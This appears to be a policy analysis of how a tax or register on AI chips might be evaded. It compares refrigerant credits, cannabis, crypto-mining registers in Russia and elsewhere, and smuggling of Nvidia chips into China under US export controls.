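### When a payment creates more of the problem

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations carbon-credit scheme, factories in developing countries could destroy HFC-23 and sell credits for doing so. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits because the scheme treated HFC-23 as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide.

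If a factory produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant, destroying that gas would earn it 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant, or about €3,500 at €10 each. Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He valued the credits at €4.7 billion and estimated that capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

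To deter factories from producing extra HFC-23 just to earn credits, the designers of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) admitted only factories that were already operating in the early 2000s and limited the amount of gas each could claim for. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that some factories still produced more HFC-23 when they could claim credits than when they couldn't. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that Russian factories under a related scheme raised their waste gas production to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits from it. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

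A government that paid owners to hand in unregistered chips could create a similar problem. If it offered $10,000 for an old chip that sold for $6,000 abroad, dealers would import chips to collect the difference. Limiting the offer to chips already in the country would help, but only if someone had already recorded their serial numbers, which would amount to registering them.

### Legal cannabis and its old competitors

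The tobacco and diesel markets began as legal markets and then lost customers to untaxed sellers, whereas legal cannabis sellers in Canada and California had to win customers from an existing illegal market.

Canada legalised recreational cannabis sales in October 2018, with an excise of C$1 per gram or 10% of the producer's price, whichever was higher. Late in 2019, buyers told Statistics Canada that they were paying about C$10.30 a gram for legal cannabis and C$5.73 for illegal. Legal prices then fell and many more shops opened. By 2023, roughly seven in ten users in official surveys said they bought legally. Cheaper supply and easier access probably caused most of this shift, since the government hadn't cut the tax, and a fixed charge of C$1 a gram takes a larger share of the price as cannabis gets cheaper.

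California has done worse, with licensed sellers supplying only around 40% of the cannabis Californians used in 2024, as estimated in a study by ERA Economics for the state's cannabis regulator. Legal sellers pay a 15% state excise, sales tax and often a local tax. Until July 2022, growers also paid a tax by weight. The state raised the excise to 19% in July 2025 and reversed the increase three months later.

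Taxes are only part of the difference, because many Californian cities and counties don't allow cannabis shops, licences are expensive, and illegal growers also supply states where cannabis remains banned. The figures also aren't directly comparable, since Canada's counts people and California's counts cannabis. If the heaviest users are the most likely to buy illegally, the Canadian figure overstates the legal market's size.

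Licence costs fall hardest on small compute operators. If registration and inspection cost $100,000 a year, they add just over 1 cent per chip-hour for a firm with 1,000 busy chips, but more than 11 cents for a firm with 100. The smaller firm might stay off the register even if the levy were low.

### Where AI chips fit

The table compares the four markets with AI chips on the features that seem to matter most.

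| Market | Ease of hiding | Suppliers | Price gap | Marking at source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco in Australia | Easy to ship, but shops have to be visible | Many foreign factories and some illegal local growers | Excise several times the pre-tax price | Plain packaging, which illicit packs often lack |
| Diesel in the United States | Easy before the dye, harder afterwards | Many dealers, but fewer terminals | Moderate | Dye in untaxed fuel |
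| HFCs in Europe | Fairly easy in cylinders | Few large producers, many importers | Several-fold at the 2018 peak | Ban on disposable cylinders |
| Cannabis in Canada and California | Easy to grow and sell | Very many growers | Legal price about 80% higher in Canada in late 2019 | Labels on legal products |
| AI chips | Small sites easy, large sites hard | Very few chipmakers, many resellers | 25% under a 50-cent levy on a $2 chip-hour | Serial numbers, but no general register |

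AI chips look easier to tax than tobacco or cannabis in most respects. An H100 can't be produced illicitly on a small scale, as cannabis can. The price gap between taxed and untaxed chips would also be modest unless the government set a very high rate, although export controls can make it much larger. Diesel is probably the most useful comparison, because it passes through a few places where it can be controlled before it is widely distributed, and marking it there makes later inspections cheaper.

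Confiscation would also hurt a chip owner more than a cigarette smuggler. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and would owe $12,500 in levy over 25,000 hours of use. If an authority seized 30% of hidden chips before their owners had used them, each remaining chip would in effect cost nearly $43,000, and the extra $13,000 would slightly exceed the tax saved. In Australia, a similar seizure rate left cigarette smugglers with large profits because a pack costs so little compared with the tax on it. Seizing chips would deter owners less if it happened after three years, when they had already had most of the use out of them.

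The comparison is also limited because chips are durable. A cigarette smuggler has to bring in new stock constantly, and every delivery gives customs or a rival another chance to expose the business. An owner who gets a chip past the authorities once can use it for years. Closing the supply route therefore reduces illicit smoking within weeks, as stocks run out, but leaves the hidden chips running. Because a chip isn't used up like a cigarette, a lawful buyer can also take a registered one off the record later.

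The small number of chipmakers makes tracking easier only for new chips. It also gives those companies a lot of influence over any tracking scheme, and Canada's experience with tobacco manufacturers is a reason not to leave the checking to chipmakers alone.

For safety, the biggest difference between these goods and AI compute is how harm accumulates. A tonne of HFCs warms the climate by about the same amount whether or not its importer had a quota, so a scheme that covers 84% of the gas achieves most of its purpose. A tax on AI chips that covered 84% of computing could likewise raise plenty of revenue, but the remaining 16% might be used only for harmless tasks such as answering customer emails, or it might include the training run that the government most wanted to stop. All these studies estimate market shares, which wouldn't show which was the case.

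## Cryptocurrency mining: taxing computation on unregistered machines

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that guess numbers until one satisfies the network's rules, and the first miner to find such a number earns new coins. Finding one takes so many attempts that miners run specialised machines day and night and spend much of their income on electricity.

Mining is the nearest precedent for a compute tax. Governments have taxed, licensed, registered and banned it, and in every country described here many miners stayed off the official records. Like AI chips, mining machines last for years. Russia is the best recent case, though nearly all the figures on it come from officials and the industry.

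### Russia's register of miners

Russia legalised mining on 1 November 2024 and opened its register the same day. Companies and individual entrepreneurs must register before they can mine. Private citizens can mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, a limit quoted in the Russian Supreme Court's *Дело № АКПИ25-543* (2025). That is enough to run two modern mining machines, or about six H100s, around the clock. All miners, including citizens exempt from registration, must report what they have mined each month, according to TASS's *More than 1,000 miners, infrastructure operators have legalized their activities*.

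The Federal Tax Service both runs the register and collects the tax, so miners who register identify themselves to the tax collector. In November 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended against moving the service's supervision of mining to the finance ministry, according to Prime's *Комитет ГД не поддержал передачу ФНС контроля за майнингом криптовалюты* (2026).

The tax falls on profit rather than on machines or computation. Under the Federal Tax Service's guidance, profit is the value of the coins when the miner receives them, minus costs such as electricity. The tax service therefore has to know what a miner earned and spent, which is more than it would need to know to charge a fee per machine.

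### What share of miners registered

In June 2025 the finance ministry said that only about 30% of miners had registered, but the latest official figures suggest a much lower share. Vedomosti's *В России появится уголовная ответственность за незаконный майнинг* (2026) reports that 1,489 miners (609 companies and 880 entrepreneurs) were on the register in March 2026, while the tax service thought that about 50,000 people and firms might be mining. On those figures, about 3% had registered. Vedomosti's *ФНС сообщила о легализации свыше 5500 майнеров* (2026) reports that another 4,000 private citizens below the limit had come forward by February. Including them raises the share to about 11%.

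The figure of 50,000 is a rough expert estimate, and others are far higher. Anatoly Aksakov, who chairs the parliamentary committee on financial markets, puts the number of illegal miners at 190,000, according to Business Magazine's *Russia hosts 190,000 illegal miners and 200,000 clandestine crypto farms*. By that figure, fewer than 1% of miners are registered.

The Stolypin Institute, a Russian economic think tank, gave a more optimistic estimate in March 2025. It put "grey" mining at a minimum of 30%, or 35% including "black" mining, according to PLUSworld's *Tardy regulation of mining caused Russia's 14 bn rubles losses in 2018-2024* (2025). Grey miners typically pay household electricity rates and don't register, while black miners steal electricity.

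These estimates could all be roughly right if some count miners and others count how much mining they do. Russian miners use about 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 2% of the country's electricity, according to energy ministry figures that an industry representative gave to TASS. *Russia Crypto Mining Tax Revenues Lag Despite Rising Use* (2026) repeats these figures. If 48,500 unregistered miners each used exactly the 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month that the law allows, together they would use 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 22% of what all miners use. The registered 3% would then do 78% of the mining, averaging about one megawatt each. Many unregistered miners use more than the limit, so their share is probably larger, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

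A compute register could cover a small share of owners but a fairly large share of computing, which matters more for revenue.

### What Russia collected

The tax service expected miners to owe 567 million roubles (about $7 million) for 2025, according to RIA Novosti's *ФНС назвала сумму налогов, которую заплатят майнеры криптовалют за 2025 год* (2026). The original plan was about 6 billion roubles. Spread over 16 billion kilowatt-hours, the tax comes to 3.5 kopecks per kilowatt-hour, or less than a twentieth of a US cent. Salinas's bill would charge American data centres more than twenty times that rate.

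Evasion explains only part of this. The tax service blames low registration, a weak dollar, a low bitcoin price, more expensive electricity and tougher competition among miners. Revenue from a profit tax is very sensitive to all of these. Trautman (2026) assumes in *Майнинг*, a study for the Russian rating agency ACRA, that a modern machine earns 0.00012 bitcoin a day. At the study's July 2026 prices, that is about 540 roubles, or 6.1 roubles per kilowatt-hour the machine uses.

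Suppose a registered company pays 5.5 roubles for that kilowatt-hour and has no other costs. It makes a profit of 60 kopecks and owes 15 kopecks in tax at the 25% company rate. If the bitcoin price falls by 10%, nearly all of the profit and tax disappear, although the machine is computing as much as before. From the tax return alone, an official couldn't easily distinguish a bad year from a false declaration. A levy on electricity or chip-hours would at least avoid that confusion.

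### Tax, cheap power and bans

Tax is probably not the main reason miners stay hidden. In the same example, a miner who steals electricity saves 5.5 roubles on power and only 15 kopecks on tax. Miners can also save on power, though less, by paying household rates, which Russia keeps low by charging other customers more.

The state grid company Rosseti puts the damage from illegal mining at 4.7 billion roubles in 2025, up from 1.3 billion in 2024, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Ущерб от нелегального майнинга в РФ достиг 4,7 млрд рублей*. The 2025 figure is about eight times what miners owed in tax. Rosseti has a reason to blame miners for trouble on its network, so I would treat its estimate as rough.

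Cheap power would be a much weaker motive for hiding AI chips than for hiding mining machines. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour and rents for perhaps $2, so stealing the power would save only about 5% of the rent. Unregistered mining in Russia is therefore a poor predictor of how many firms would evade a small compute tax. But a tax of 50 cents an hour would be five times the electricity bill and would become the main reason to hide the chips.

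Bans give miners a different reason to hide, because a miner in a region that forbids mining can't register and must otherwise stop or move. Twelve Russian regions had full bans by July 2026, according to Trautman. CNews' *В Москве запретили заниматься майнингом* (2026) reports that the government has since announced a ban through the end of 2032 for Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk region.

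Bans seem to relieve local grids. sia.ru's *Конец «серой» зоны* (2026) says they cut the load in Siberia by 320 megawatts, which would be about a sixth of the average power that all Russian miners use. But some of the banned machines may be running in another region, which local grid readings can't show.

### What brought miners onto the register

Legalisation itself had the clearest effect. Within seven months the tax service had registered more than 1,000 miners and operators of mining sites, who previously had no legal status to apply for. By the end of 2025 there were about 1,480 miners, so registration slowed down considerably in the second half of the year. (The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes operators.)

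The slowdown raises doubts about the government's next measure, a register of mining equipment. The energy ministry proposed it in February 2025, saying it would make unregistered mining impossible. It was introduced in July in regions with a lot of mining, according to The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners* (2025). There was no visible rush to sign up, though registrations might have fallen even further without the register.

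In May 2026 the government also began requiring registered miners to report the IP addresses their machines use to connect, unless they use a registered site operator, which must then report them instead. The tax service can remove a company from the register for giving missing or false information, which bars it from mining legally for a year, according to the consultancy Acsour's *New Requirements for Miners from May 30, 2026* (2026). The addresses might help officials distinguish registered machines from unregistered ones, but removal from the register can't penalize miners who never registered.

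The register shrank for the first time in 2026. *Майнинг охладился* (CNews, 2026), citing a consultancy's analysis of tax service data, reports that 365 miners joined and 375 left between January and September, leaving 1,473 on 1 October. About 65% of those who left did so by choice. Another 32% had closed their businesses, according to Inc. Russia, so the tax service could have expelled only a few.

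The consultancy blames miners' departures from the register on high costs, ageing machines and energy ministry plans to raise their electricity rates to between two and five times the present level. Registered miners also can't use the simplified tax regimes open to other small businesses, and they owe tax on coins they haven't sold yet. Some who left have probably stopped mining. Others may have shrunk below the 6,000 kilowatt-hour limit or carried on illegally, but the register would show all of these as the same exit. Sergeeva (2026) reports in *Число майнинговых ферм в России выросло на 8%* that the number of mining farms grew between late July and September. One registered company can open several farms, so this growth doesn't prove evasion.

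Higher rates that apply only to miners who declare themselves will make registering even less attractive. Banded household rates, which most Russian regions now use, are a better approach. The first few hundred or thousand kilowatt-hours are cheap, but heavy use costs nearly as much as commercial power, so a grey miner with a large farm gains little from posing as a household.

Trautman calculates where this makes registration worthwhile. In Khakassia, a Siberian region with cheap power, the owner of ten machines would make about 233,000 roubles a year as a grey miner and 798,000 as a registered company with a suitable grid connection. In Moscow, three machines would lose 135,000 roubles a year at household rates and make 6,000 if a company registered them. Few owners would register for a profit of 6,000 roubles. Within days of the study, the government announced the Moscow ban.

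These are calculations of what a sensible miner would do, and nobody has yet shown that the bands moved miners onto the register. They also depend heavily on location. Trautman finds that running two machines, which requires no registration, would be profitable in 37 of 83 regions, while registering a slightly larger farm would be profitable in very few. Miners in much of the country therefore do best by staying small enough to avoid registration.

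### Russia's proposed criminal penalties

The lower house of parliament gave first approval on 27 May 2026 to a bill that would make unregistered mining a crime when it causes serious damage or brings in more than 3.5 million roubles. Fines would be up to 1.5 million roubles. For organised groups, or for damage or income above roughly 13 million roubles, the maximum would be a 2.5 million rouble fine or five years in prison.

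On Trautman's figures, 18 machines would earn about 3.5 million roubles in a year, so the bill would not cover the smallest farms. First offenders in the lower category could avoid prosecution by paying for the damage plus twice that amount to the state, according to Interfax's *Проект закона об ответственности за незаконный майнинг принят Думой в I чтении*. If the damage was 4 million roubles, they would pay 12 million, but at a 10% chance of detection the expected cost is only 1.2 million.

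Prison might frighten company managers more than a fine, particularly if the fine would bankrupt the company anyway. Lawyers who spoke to Vedomosti were divided. Elizaveta Lobuteva of the law firm White Stone thought the threat could encourage registration, but pointed out that the gap between the numbers of actual and registered miners does not show how much damage they do. The same objection would apply to prosecuting people for owning undeclared AI chips.

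### Kazakhstan's electricity levy

Kazakhstan taxed miners' electricity use instead of their profit. From January 2022, miners owed 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour, then about a quarter of a US cent. If every miner paid, the same levy on all the power that Russian miners use would raise about 2.8 billion roubles at 2026 exchange rates, nearly five times what Russia expected to collect from miners for 2025.

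Most cryptocurrency mining in Kazakhstan apparently went unregistered. Many miners had moved there from China in 2021, and late that year the energy ministry estimated that registered miners were drawing about 600 megawatts and unregistered ones up to 1,200. Declared mining then seems to have shrunk. The state collected roughly 3 billion tenge from miners in 2022. If all of it came from the levy of 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour, miners declared about 3 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of about 350 megawatts.

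One reason is that registration made miners easy to switch off. During a power shortage in January 2022, the grid operator cut the supply to the mining farms it knew about, while an undeclared farm posing as a factory could keep running. The authorities also pursued undeclared farms, and by mid-March had shut 106 and seized more than 67,000 machines. This crackdown probably did more to reduce hidden mining than a levy of 1 tenge could, though there is no reliable count of the farms that survived.

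Kazakhstan then introduced licences and a sliding levy of 1 to 10 tenge, with the highest rates for miners who bought the cheapest electricity. The levy removes the advantage of subsidised electricity for miners who declare their machines. It also gives miners a stronger incentive to hide them, as the evasion condition in the tax model predicts, because avoiding a levy of 10 tenge saves ten times as much as avoiding a levy of 1 tenge.

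Neighbouring Kyrgyzstan has only two legal farms, both under state supervision. They used 213 million kilowatt-hours in 2025, and miners paid more than 206 million soms in tax, according to 24.kg's *Energy consumption by cryptocurrency miners in Kyrgyzstan revealed*. If the payment was for that year, it comes to about 1 US cent per kilowatt-hour, more than twenty times the Russian figure. Two large sites are easier to tax than thousands of small ones. The Kyrgyz electricity total also leaves out any illegal mining, which makes the country look somewhat better in this comparison.

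### Iran's price for licensed miners

Iran has some of the cheapest household electricity in the world. When it began licensing miners in 2019, it charged them a price linked to what it earned from exporting power, several times the subsidised rate. Miners who applied for a licence therefore faced a much higher bill.

Few miners in Iran obtained licences. In May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85% of mining in the country was unlicensed. In August 2025 the head of Tehran province's electricity distribution company put the share at more than 95% of 427,000 machines. Both men were explaining blackouts and had an interest in blaming illegal miners, so the exact shares are doubtful. Still, the scheme probably didn't attract most miners, because licensed miners paid more for electricity and were ordered to shut down during summer shortages.

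The state power company offered rewards to informants, and by 2024 these were worth about $20 for each illegal machine. A modern machine earns that in a few days, so its owner could easily pay a neighbour more than the reward to stay quiet. The rewards in the Stop Stealing our Chips Act could be worth far more.

If Iran wanted cryptocurrency miners to register, it was a mistake to charge the higher electricity price only to those with a licence. A government could repeat this mistake with AI chips by charging declared data centres extra for electricity while undeclared ones in ordinary office buildings paid the normal rate. An electricity tax on all large users would avoid this, but steelworks and hospitals would have to pay it too.

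### China's ban and the miners who stayed

China went further and banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated that China did more than 40% of the world's bitcoin mining that spring, none in July and August, and 22% in September.

Cambridge infers location from the IP addresses of machines that connect to a few mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. Miners can disguise those addresses by routing their traffic through another country. Cambridge warned that disguised traffic had probably inflated its figures for Germany and Ireland. It thought many Chinese miners had kept mining in secret and later become less careful about hiding their location.

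But many machines must really have stopped. Anyone can estimate the bitcoin network's total computing power from how quickly it produces new blocks of transactions. That total fell by about half between May and early July 2021, roughly the drop we would expect if nearly all Chinese miners had switched off. Some of the September jump may therefore have been machines restarting, and the IP data can't separate the two explanations.

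Chinese mining has since recovered. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share was about 14% according to the industry tracker Hashrate Index, and 15% to 20% according to another firm, CryptoQuant. Both estimates are well below China's old share, but the whole network was doing around six times as much computing as in spring 2021. By these estimates, miners in China now do more computing than they did before the ban, although on much more efficient machines.

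A government would have less information about AI computing than about cryptocurrency mining. No public signal shows the world's total AI computing, so if a ban or a tax drove half of it into hiding, officials might not know that the total had stayed the same. They would have to rely on chip sales and on power use, which is a poor way to detect small sites.

### Splitting mining into small pieces

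Each mining machine makes its guesses independently and needs to send only occasional short messages to its pool. A miner can therefore spread a hundred machines over fifty flats with almost no disadvantage except inconvenience. Under the Russian exemption, the two machines in each flat could run unregistered if each pair belonged to a different resident.

Frontier AI training is much harder than mining to divide among small sites, because the chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data and household internet connections are far too slow for that. The firm with 1,000 chips would need about 170 flats to stay under the Russian limit, and chips scattered that way would be almost useless for training a large model together. Running finished models (inference) is closer to mining, because one or a few chips can answer each customer's request largely on their own. A government that exempts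 small sites should probably expect more inference than training to escape its rules.

A bitcoin miner can sell its coins to strangers who don't know where the machine is, whereas a company selling AI services has clients and invoices that a tax office can check. Registration ought therefore to do better than 3% among such companies. A developer secretly training a model for its own use looks more like a miner.

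## The trade in AI chips: what export controls and fees show about evasion

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This ban created a legal barrier and a large price gap for the same hardware that a compute levy would cover, though it isn't a tax. No other policy has done so on a comparable scale. Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to license sales of one older chip to China for a 25% charge, which partly replaces the ban with a price.

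### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's. The central estimate for the number of chips is 466,000.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. One, its diversion estimate, starts with chips that left lawful supply chains. Public allegations from 2024 and 2025, many of which no court has tested, add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, according to press reports that Epoch uses, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000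 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A stock check like this can show that 50,000 chips are missing but not where they went, so Epoch allows for the possibility that none, some or all of them reached China.

Epoch then discounts the total for false or exaggerated allegations and divides it by the detection rate, the share of the trade it thinks journalists and investigators have discovered. If 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discount, the true total is 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, 520,000 at 25%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch's main text gives 10% to 80% as the plausible range for this rate (a footnote says 10% to 60%), so this assumption alone can change the estimate by a factor of eight.

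Epoch based its middle value for the detection rate, about 25%, partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so using it as evidence of how often a tax office would catch a firm hiding chips would be circular. The rate also counts a scheme as detected whenever anyone finds out about it, even if the chips arrived long before and nobody pays a penalty.

The resale estimate starts with dealers inside China, where selling these chips isn't illegal and dealers can look for customers fairly openly. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. For example, 75 dealers each selling 1,500 chips a year would sell 112,500. If that were 82% of the trade, the total would be about 137,000. The weak point is sales per dealer, for which Epoch's usual range is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

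The diversion method gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method gives 700,000. The two estimates support each other only weakly, because both methods rely on press reports and probably count some of the same chips. Epoch averages simulated results from the two methods, which narrows the range. The real uncertainty is wider if the press reports bias both estimates in the same direction.

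An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000, but Epoch took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS, so the two estimates aren't independent.

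Customs records provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap were AI servers at the average price in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is consistent with Epoch's total, but it covers only one route. Trade statistics can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, as with Europe's refrigerant gases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says its own count from public records is almost certainly too low.

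The comparison works only because the servers appeared in China's records. A firm evading a domestic tax would want to keep its chips out of any record its own government could see.

### What buyers pay for a smuggled chip

Epoch puts resale prices in the cases it studied at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. In two deals for which it lists both prices, buyers paid $103 million for about $50 million of hardware (about 2.1 times the maker's price) and $230 million for $180 million of hardware (about 1.3 times).

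Prices have changed a lot since then. The best price series is for Nvidia's B300 server, which holds eight Blackwell chips. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026) gives prices for late 2025 and April 2026. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* relays later prices from the Financial Times. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reports prices from November.

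| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| Later in 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | About $600,000 (implied) | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

The sources disagree about the American price, which matters most for the first row. If the American price were $400,000, the ratio for late 2025 would be about 1.4.

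Many of these are also asking prices. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this is true of a quote for a server with eight H200s, an older chip. Dealers were asking more than 6 million yuan for the server in late October, while a university's purchasing record from the same month lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan. The server has other expensive parts, but they probably don't explain the whole difference.

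### How large a levy buyers would pay

These prices give a rough idea of what evasion costs, and so of how high a levy could go before buyers preferred to evade it. The levy of 50 cents an hour adds about 42% to the cost of a $30,000 chip that runs for 25,000 hours. A buyer who could instead get an untaxed chip from a smuggler at a mark-up of 50% to 100% would pay the levy. At those mark-ups, the highest levy worth paying is between 60 cents and $1.20 an hour.

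However, the 14% mark-up from late 2025 gives a limit of 17 cents, while the mark-ups from November 2026 give $4.80 to $6.00. An estimate that can vary 35-fold within about a year isn't a good basis for setting a tax rate.

Much of the variation in mark-ups probably comes from profit rather than the cost of evasion. A mark-up has to cover the smuggler's expenses and risk, but sellers can charge far more than that when chips are scarce. Smuggled servers seem to have been fairly plentiful in late 2025, so competition may have pushed the price close to the cost of smuggling. That makes 14% a better guess at the cost of evasion than 400%, although it is too low if the comparison used a higher American price than buyers really faced. CNAS estimates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, which also suggests that part of the usual mark-up is profit.

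Buying a smuggled server has drawbacks besides the price. Nvidia doesn't service or support diverted systems. The Standard's sources also say many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear American sanctions.

Evading a domestic levy would also probably cost much less per chip than smuggling, because a firm could buy the chip lawfully and leave it off its tax return. But the firm would be breaking its own country's law, whereas a Chinese buyer mainly risks American sanctions. Chip prices in China don't show which difference matters more.

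Avoiding a levy of a few cents per chip-hour probably wouldn't save enough to pay for a smuggling trade. Salinas's electricity tax, at about 1 cent per chip-hour, and a 3% receipts tax, at about 6 cents, are well below even the 17-cent limit. Gallego's 10% tax, at about 20 cents, is slightly above it.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier export controls, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence for it. The United States lifted that restriction in July, so Chinese buyers lost their main legal source of Nvidia chips for about three months. This episode is a rough test of whether closing a legal market expands the illegal one.

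The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during those months. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of its estimate for all of 2025. The reported sum doesn't show that smuggling sped up, though the report may have missed much of the trade. Epoch still thinks that the tighter controls increased smuggling, and that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the ban ended.

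Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips were becoming available the same spring, which complicates the comparison. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case reached China in April and May 2025, and the Financial Times found that a Blackwell chip was the most sought-after model. Some buyers may have wanted Blackwells even if they could still have bought H20s.

The end of the ban is also hard to interpret, because China soon imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports. Epoch can't tell whether smuggling recovered as a result. According to Thubron, the American government also made a deal to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from certain AI chip sales to China. But so few H20s entered the country that the deal didn't test how buyers respond to a charge.

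### A 25% charge on the H200

The H200 is a better test in principle. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for domestic use, exports can't reduce supply to American customers, the Chinese buyer must follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

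Legally, the charge is an import tariff. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and that the arrangement required Nvidia to ship them through the United States so that the government could collect 25% there. The reason is probably that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

This is a practical way to collect a charge on chips. Like dyeing diesel at the terminal, it relies on a single point that every lawful chip has to pass, and the laboratory test lets officials record each one. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500, or 30 cents per hour over 25,000 hours. That 25% charge is less than the usual smuggling mark-up of 50% to 100%, so a Chinese company that could buy H200s freely at the taxed price would have little reason to use a smuggler.

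Few companies have had that choice. Nvidia hadn't shipped any H200s to China under the new policy by April 2026, because the US and Chinese governments still disagreed about the conditions. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers.

Sales then rose briefly. In the quarter ending on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from Hopper, the H200's generation, to China. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She didn't explain why.

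If all $2.4 billion came from H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips and the tariff raised up to $600 million. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that two unnamed people told Reuters about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At the same price, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's sales. Unless the chips were far cheaper or Nvidia recorded most of the sales elsewhere, the 600,000 figure is probably too high.

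Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales. Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but the government hadn't approved imports on a large scale. In July, officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. The weak sales are therefore almost no evidence of whether buyers would accept a 25% charge. The high price of H200 servers inside China suggests that many would have paid it if Beijing had let them import the chips.

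It is hard to tell why some H200s still reach China by indirect routes. A buyer might use such a route to avoid Washington's tariff or to get around Beijing's import limits, and the grey-market price reflects both. A useful test of the tariff's effect would require China to allow imports freely and someone to measure smuggling before and after. Even then, the tariff's effect would be difficult to separate from the effects of the American volume limit and customer checks.

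### Enforcement with a small budget

When CNAS published its report in June 2025, BIS had an annual budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls. The smugglers in the three cases for which CNAS estimated profits had probably made more than twice that amount. The White House had asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget to $313 million for 2026. CNAS argues that extra enforcement would pay for itself, because several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. But the government can collect such penalties only from defendants who can pay, and a company set up for a single deal may have nothing left by the time it is caught.

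Prosecutions of large intermediaries seem to have had more effect than one would expect from the budget. In March 2026 American authorities charged a co-founder of Supermicro. The following month, industry sources told Reuters that the supply of smuggled servers was drying up, and the price of a B300 server in China had risen from about 4 million yuan to 7 million since late 2025. If a few large schemes carry most of the trade, as the known cases suggest, stopping one can make chips noticeably scarcer.

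The price rise doesn't prove that smuggling fell, though. Chinese demand for computing was also growing very quickly. Three leading AI developers reported that use of their models had risen as much as six- or seven-fold since December. Strong demand would raise the price even if smugglers brought in more servers than before. Epoch's estimates of the number of smuggled chips stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show whether smuggling fell.

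Countries that chips pass through can also enforce the rules. Malaysia has required permits for exporting and transshipping American AI chips since 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30, worth about $12 million, in October, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the two seizures came to about 800 chips, or 0.3% of the 280,000 that Epoch thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025. Officials in Malaysia and elsewhere have made other seizures, but these would need to be very large for the share of smuggled chips seized to approach the 27% to 37% of illicit tobacco that Australia intercepts.

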